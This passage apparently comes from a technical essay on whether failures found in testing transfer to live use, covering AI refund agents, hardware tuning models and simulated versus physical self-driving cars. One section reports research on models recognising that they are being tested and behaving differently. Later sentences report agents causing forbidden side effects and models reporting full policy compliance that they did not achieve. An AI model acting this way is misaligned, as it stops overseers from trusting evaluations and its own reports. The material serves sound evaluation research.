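Every mechanism without a square must stay the same. Ma and Eisty list stable mechanisms among the assumptions that recur in causal testing. A provider's unannounced model update or an edit to the planner's instructions can break this assumption. Some changes also alter the graph. For example, if the planner gains a tool for looking up the courier's delivery record, that record becomes a new cause of the refund. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) explains that the standard theory assumes both settings share one graph. The tester would therefore have to draw a new one.

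The tester must also have measured the effect modifiers, the features that change the size of the trigger's effect, that differ between the settings. Randomizing the dates removes confounding within the tests, but it doesn't make the test requests resemble live ones. Suppose that for business accounts, conflicting dates add 30 points to the failure rate when the message is in German and 10 when it is in English. If half the test messages were in German, the average is the 20 points in the table. If 80% of live business messages are in German, the effect is 26 points, but a tester who didn't record the language can't make this correction. Pearl and Bareinboim's rules treat every variable as a possible effect modifier, but if the tester has good reason to think that a feature raises the failure rate equally with either kind of date, it doesn't matter how common that feature is.

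Finally, the tests must cover every group that uses the live system. Suppose 80% of live requests come from businesses, 10% from consumers and 10% from marketplace sellers, whom the tester never included. If the effect is 20 points for businesses and 5 for consumers, those two groups contribute 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 16.5 points to the average effect. The effect for sellers could be anything from −100 to 100 points, so the overall effect is between 6.5 and 26.5. Testing some sellers' requests would narrow this range.

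### When a model recognises a test

For a test result to hold in live use, being tested must not change the system's behaviour in a way that alters the effect. Suppose the planner detects artificial requests and checks their dates more carefully. Business requests with conflicting dates might then fail 40% of the time in tests but 55% of the time in live use. If requests with consistent dates fail 20% of the time in both, the effect is 20 percentage points in tests and 35 in live use. More tests of the same kind can't reveal this difference, because the planner would check the dates more carefully in those tests too.

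Language models have information about whether they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to distinguish evaluation prompts from prompts in ordinary use. For each of the six models, the best probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a model may contain this information without using it.

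*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do so, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that such a difference is possible, but not that it is common in models without this training. According to Knecht and colleagues (2026), reasoning models that mention being tested still behave much as they otherwise would. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

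An ordinary refund request probably gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than a staged moral dilemma does, but test requests often contain placeholder names or order numbers like 12345. The tester can add such clues to a random half of the requests and see whether the effect of conflicting dates changes. If the effect doesn't change, that is only weakly reassuring, since the planner may have recognised both halves as tests. It would be better to run copies of live requests with payments switched off and compare the results with those from requests written for the test that have the same features.

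### Combining tests of components

Transport is easier when the tester can reuse results for individual components, as with the reader's garbling rates. If M is the reader's output, the tests of the reader and the planner combine as

$$P(F{=}1 \mid do(S{=}s), D{=}d) = \sum_m P(M{=}m \mid do(S{=}s))\,P(F{=}1 \mid do(M{=}m), D{=}d),$$

where S is the invoice format. This requires M to include everything through which the format affects the refund. The reader must also garble dates equally often whether or not the customer's dates conflict, and no unrecorded feature may make both components fail on the same requests.

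That last condition often fails when components share a language model. Suppose the reader misreads 10% of dates, the planner misses 20% of the errors that a tester inserts at random, and a refund goes wrong only when the planner misses an error. The component tests then predict a failure rate of 2%. But if both components misinterpret the same date formats, the planner might miss 80% of the reader's actual errors, and the failure rate would be 8%.

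Some failures don't appear in tests of single components. *MASEval* (2026), a comparison of agent systems, describes one that occurred when the model GPT-5-mini ran with smolagents, a framework that supplies a model with instructions and tools. The framework required a tool call at every step, and the model responded by repeatedly asking the user for clarification.

Replacing an upstream component can also invalidate tests of the components that depend on it. Suppose a new reader misreads 30% of scans instead of 40%, but its errors are clean, plausible dates that the planner always accepts. From the old planner tests, the tester would predict a failure rate of 0.3 × 72% + 0.7 × 5% = 25% when the customer's dates conflict. The actual rate is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 5% = 33.5%, slightly higher than with the old reader. The planner hasn't changed, but "garbled" now covers errors that it never received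 in its tests. The tester has to run the planner on a sample of the new reader's output to discover this.

Something similar happens when developers upgrade an agent with a long-term memory. An embedding model turns stored text into lists of numbers so the system can search it by meaning. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports that changing the embedding model could alter which evidence reached the model reading the memory, even though the stored text stayed the same. Compatibility also depended on the direction of the change, so a test of moving from model A to model B doesn't show what happens when moving from B to A.

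*Compositional Models for Estimating Causal Effects* (2024) proposes estimating a system's effects from models of its components, but leaves adding, replacing and removing components to future work.

### Moving a causal model to other hardware

Some of the earliest evidence on transfer comes from research on computer performance, where a failure is a configuration that makes a program unusually slow or energy-intensive. In *Unicorn*, Iqbal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) learned causal graphs linking a system's settings to its speed and energy use. They tested transfer by using a model learned on one small NVIDIA computer, the Xavier, to repair energy faults in an image-recognition program on another, the TX2.

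With 25 new measurements on the TX2, the old model gave repairs about as good as those from a full rerun of Unicorn, in about 20 minutes rather than 36. It also beat BugDoc, a method based on decision trees, which used its whole four-hour budget. Transfer accounted for little of the time saved over BugDoc, since even the full rerun of Unicorn took only 36 minutes.

Iqbal and colleagues also compared how well the coefficients of each kind of model matched across the two computers. The rank correlation was 0.49 for the causal model and 0.07 for an ordinary regression. But the reported p-value for the causal model is 0.76, so its higher correlation could easily be due to chance.

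*CAMEO* (Iqbal, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, found a correlation that reversed between machines. Runs in which the processor completed more instructions per cycle tended to take longer on the TX2 but less time on the Xavier. A memory setting called swappiness affected both instructions per cycle and running time, and higher swappiness meant slower runs on both machines. An engineer who changed machines could therefore still rely on swappiness, but would be misled by relying on instructions per cycle.

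CAMEO learns one causal model from plentiful data on the old system and another from a few measurements on the new one, then uses both to search for a good configuration. The table shows how much worse each method's best configuration was than the best of 2,000 random ones, averaged over changes in hardware, software, workload and how components were spread across machines.

| Method | What it reuses | Excess running time | Excess energy |
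|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | Causal model, combined with a new one | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| ResTune | Earlier measurements, without a causal model | 29.2% | 81.2% |
| ResTune from scratch | Nothing | 48.8% | 191.1% |
| Unicorn | Causal model, updated with new data | 55.5% | 179.9% |

Unicorn did about as well as starting from scratch. Iqbal and colleagues attribute this to bias from the old model, which Unicorn first has to correct. The causal graphs for the TX2 and the Xavier shared many arrows, but each also had some that the other lacked. A causal model can therefore be a poor starting point if the user doesn't know which of its parts have changed.

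CAMEO's lead over ResTune is large, but the two methods differ in more than their use of causality, and the researchers repeated each search only three times. ResTune did slightly better than CAMEO when a database's workload changed from reading only to an even mix of reading and updating. The two workloads produced similar data, so a causal model had less to correct.

### From simulation to physical cars

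Engineers find most failures of driving systems in simulators, and those failures may not occur on a physical car. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a simulator with a one-sixteenth-scale physical car. Three neural networks drove a lap in each while the researchers corrupted the camera images in 19 ways, such as adding fog or blur, at five strengths. Of the 285 combinations of network, corruption and strength, 58% led to equally severe outcomes in both settings, 27% to worse outcomes on the physical car and 15% to worse outcomes in simulation.

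Transfer depended on the kind of corruption. The table gives the number of laps without leaving the road, added up over the three networks.

| Corruption | Laps in each setting | Successful in simulation | Successful on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |

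Simulation made changes in lighting look much less dangerous than they were on the physical car. It made adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to steer the car off course, look more dangerous. Of 36 combinations, 16 were worse in simulation and none were worse on the car. Each network drove only one lap per combination in each setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

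The selection diagram for such tests has at least two squares, one pointing to the sensor images and one to the car's movement. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, removed these differences between simulation and reality in stages. In one setup, a small physical car moved around a track while its driving system received simulated images, so only the images were artificial. In another setup, called mixed reality, the researchers inserted simulated obstacles into the real camera and depth data. They found that differences in the images mattered more than differences in movement, and that mixed reality best reproduced failures from the real track. The tests took place indoors, on tracks a few metres long.

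Engineers at several companies said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for testing perception.

Repeating a failure in another simulator is cheaper than a physical test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search that runs each road in two simulators and favours roads on which their results agree. The researchers then ran a sample of the failing roads five times in a third simulator, and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred all five times. This rule is strict, since a road that causes failure 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of meeting it. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than a physical test, because all three may leave out the same real-world details.

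Rechecking only the failures can also miss cases that pass in simulation but fail in reality. *SimFusion* (2026) runs many tests in a simple simulator, and its developers confirmed every failure from it in a more detailed one. But in *Mind the Gap!*, 25 of 86 combinations that succeeded in simulation failed on the physical car. Retesting on the car only the half in which the network had been more uncertain during the simulated lap would have revealed 21 of those 25 failures.

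### New models and new frameworks

Companies that use language models often change their components, and recent studies show that a trigger or a repair may not hold after the change. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examined agents performing long security tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent seemed to get stuck because it couldn't work out which protocol to use, and a controlled intervention supported this explanation. When the researchers repeated the study with Gemini 3.7, the explanation no longer held, and reaching the checkpoint that had stopped the older model no longer reliably led to finishing the task.

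*SINGED* (2026) studies agents that produce a correct output while causing a forbidden side effect. Under a policy called compare-all, side effects occurred in 17 of 18 runs with the model MiniMax M2.5 and in none of 18 with its successor, M3. Compared with an alternative policy, compare-all reduced side effects from 22 to 4 in 108 runs on new versions of the original tasks. This benefit didn't carry over to a set of held-out tasks, where there were 25 side effects in 60 runs with compare-all and 26 in 60 with the alternative.

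Even identical instructions can have different effects on different models. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) gave three models the same persona, memory and rules and tested whether they followed policy under pressure, in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields. The persona, memory and rules greatly improved one model's compliance but made little difference to the other two. Every model reported full compliance, so finding out whether the new planner will follow the refund policy requires testing it, not just asking it.

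Changing the framework around a model can matter as much as changing the model. *AgentCanary* (2026) ran the same security tasks with eight models on three frameworks. The frameworks' average scores were nearly equal, at 50.4, 51.8 and 52.3, but individual models' scores changed by up to 15 points between frameworks, and no framework was best for every model. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the agreement between model rankings from different frameworks was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from nearly 0 to 0.58.

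Some evidence also suggests that frameworks matter less. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Gringras (2026) made 62,808 runs with six models in four configurations and found only small effects on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash technical report (2026) states that the model's abilities transfer well across frameworks. Even if both results are true, particular triggers could still fail to transfer. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes that a framework can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score, and a tester looking for triggers needs to know which tasks fail.

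A method for finding or repairing failures may transfer better than the failures themselves. *AgentTether* (2026) uses a graph of each failed run to diagnose the failure and guide another attempt. On banking tasks, this repaired 47% of 83 failures with Qwen3.7-max and 60% of 86 with GPT-5.4, compared with about 27% and 17% for retries without guidance. Each model had its own set of failed tasks, and the method made a new diagnosis for each run instead of reusing one from the other model.
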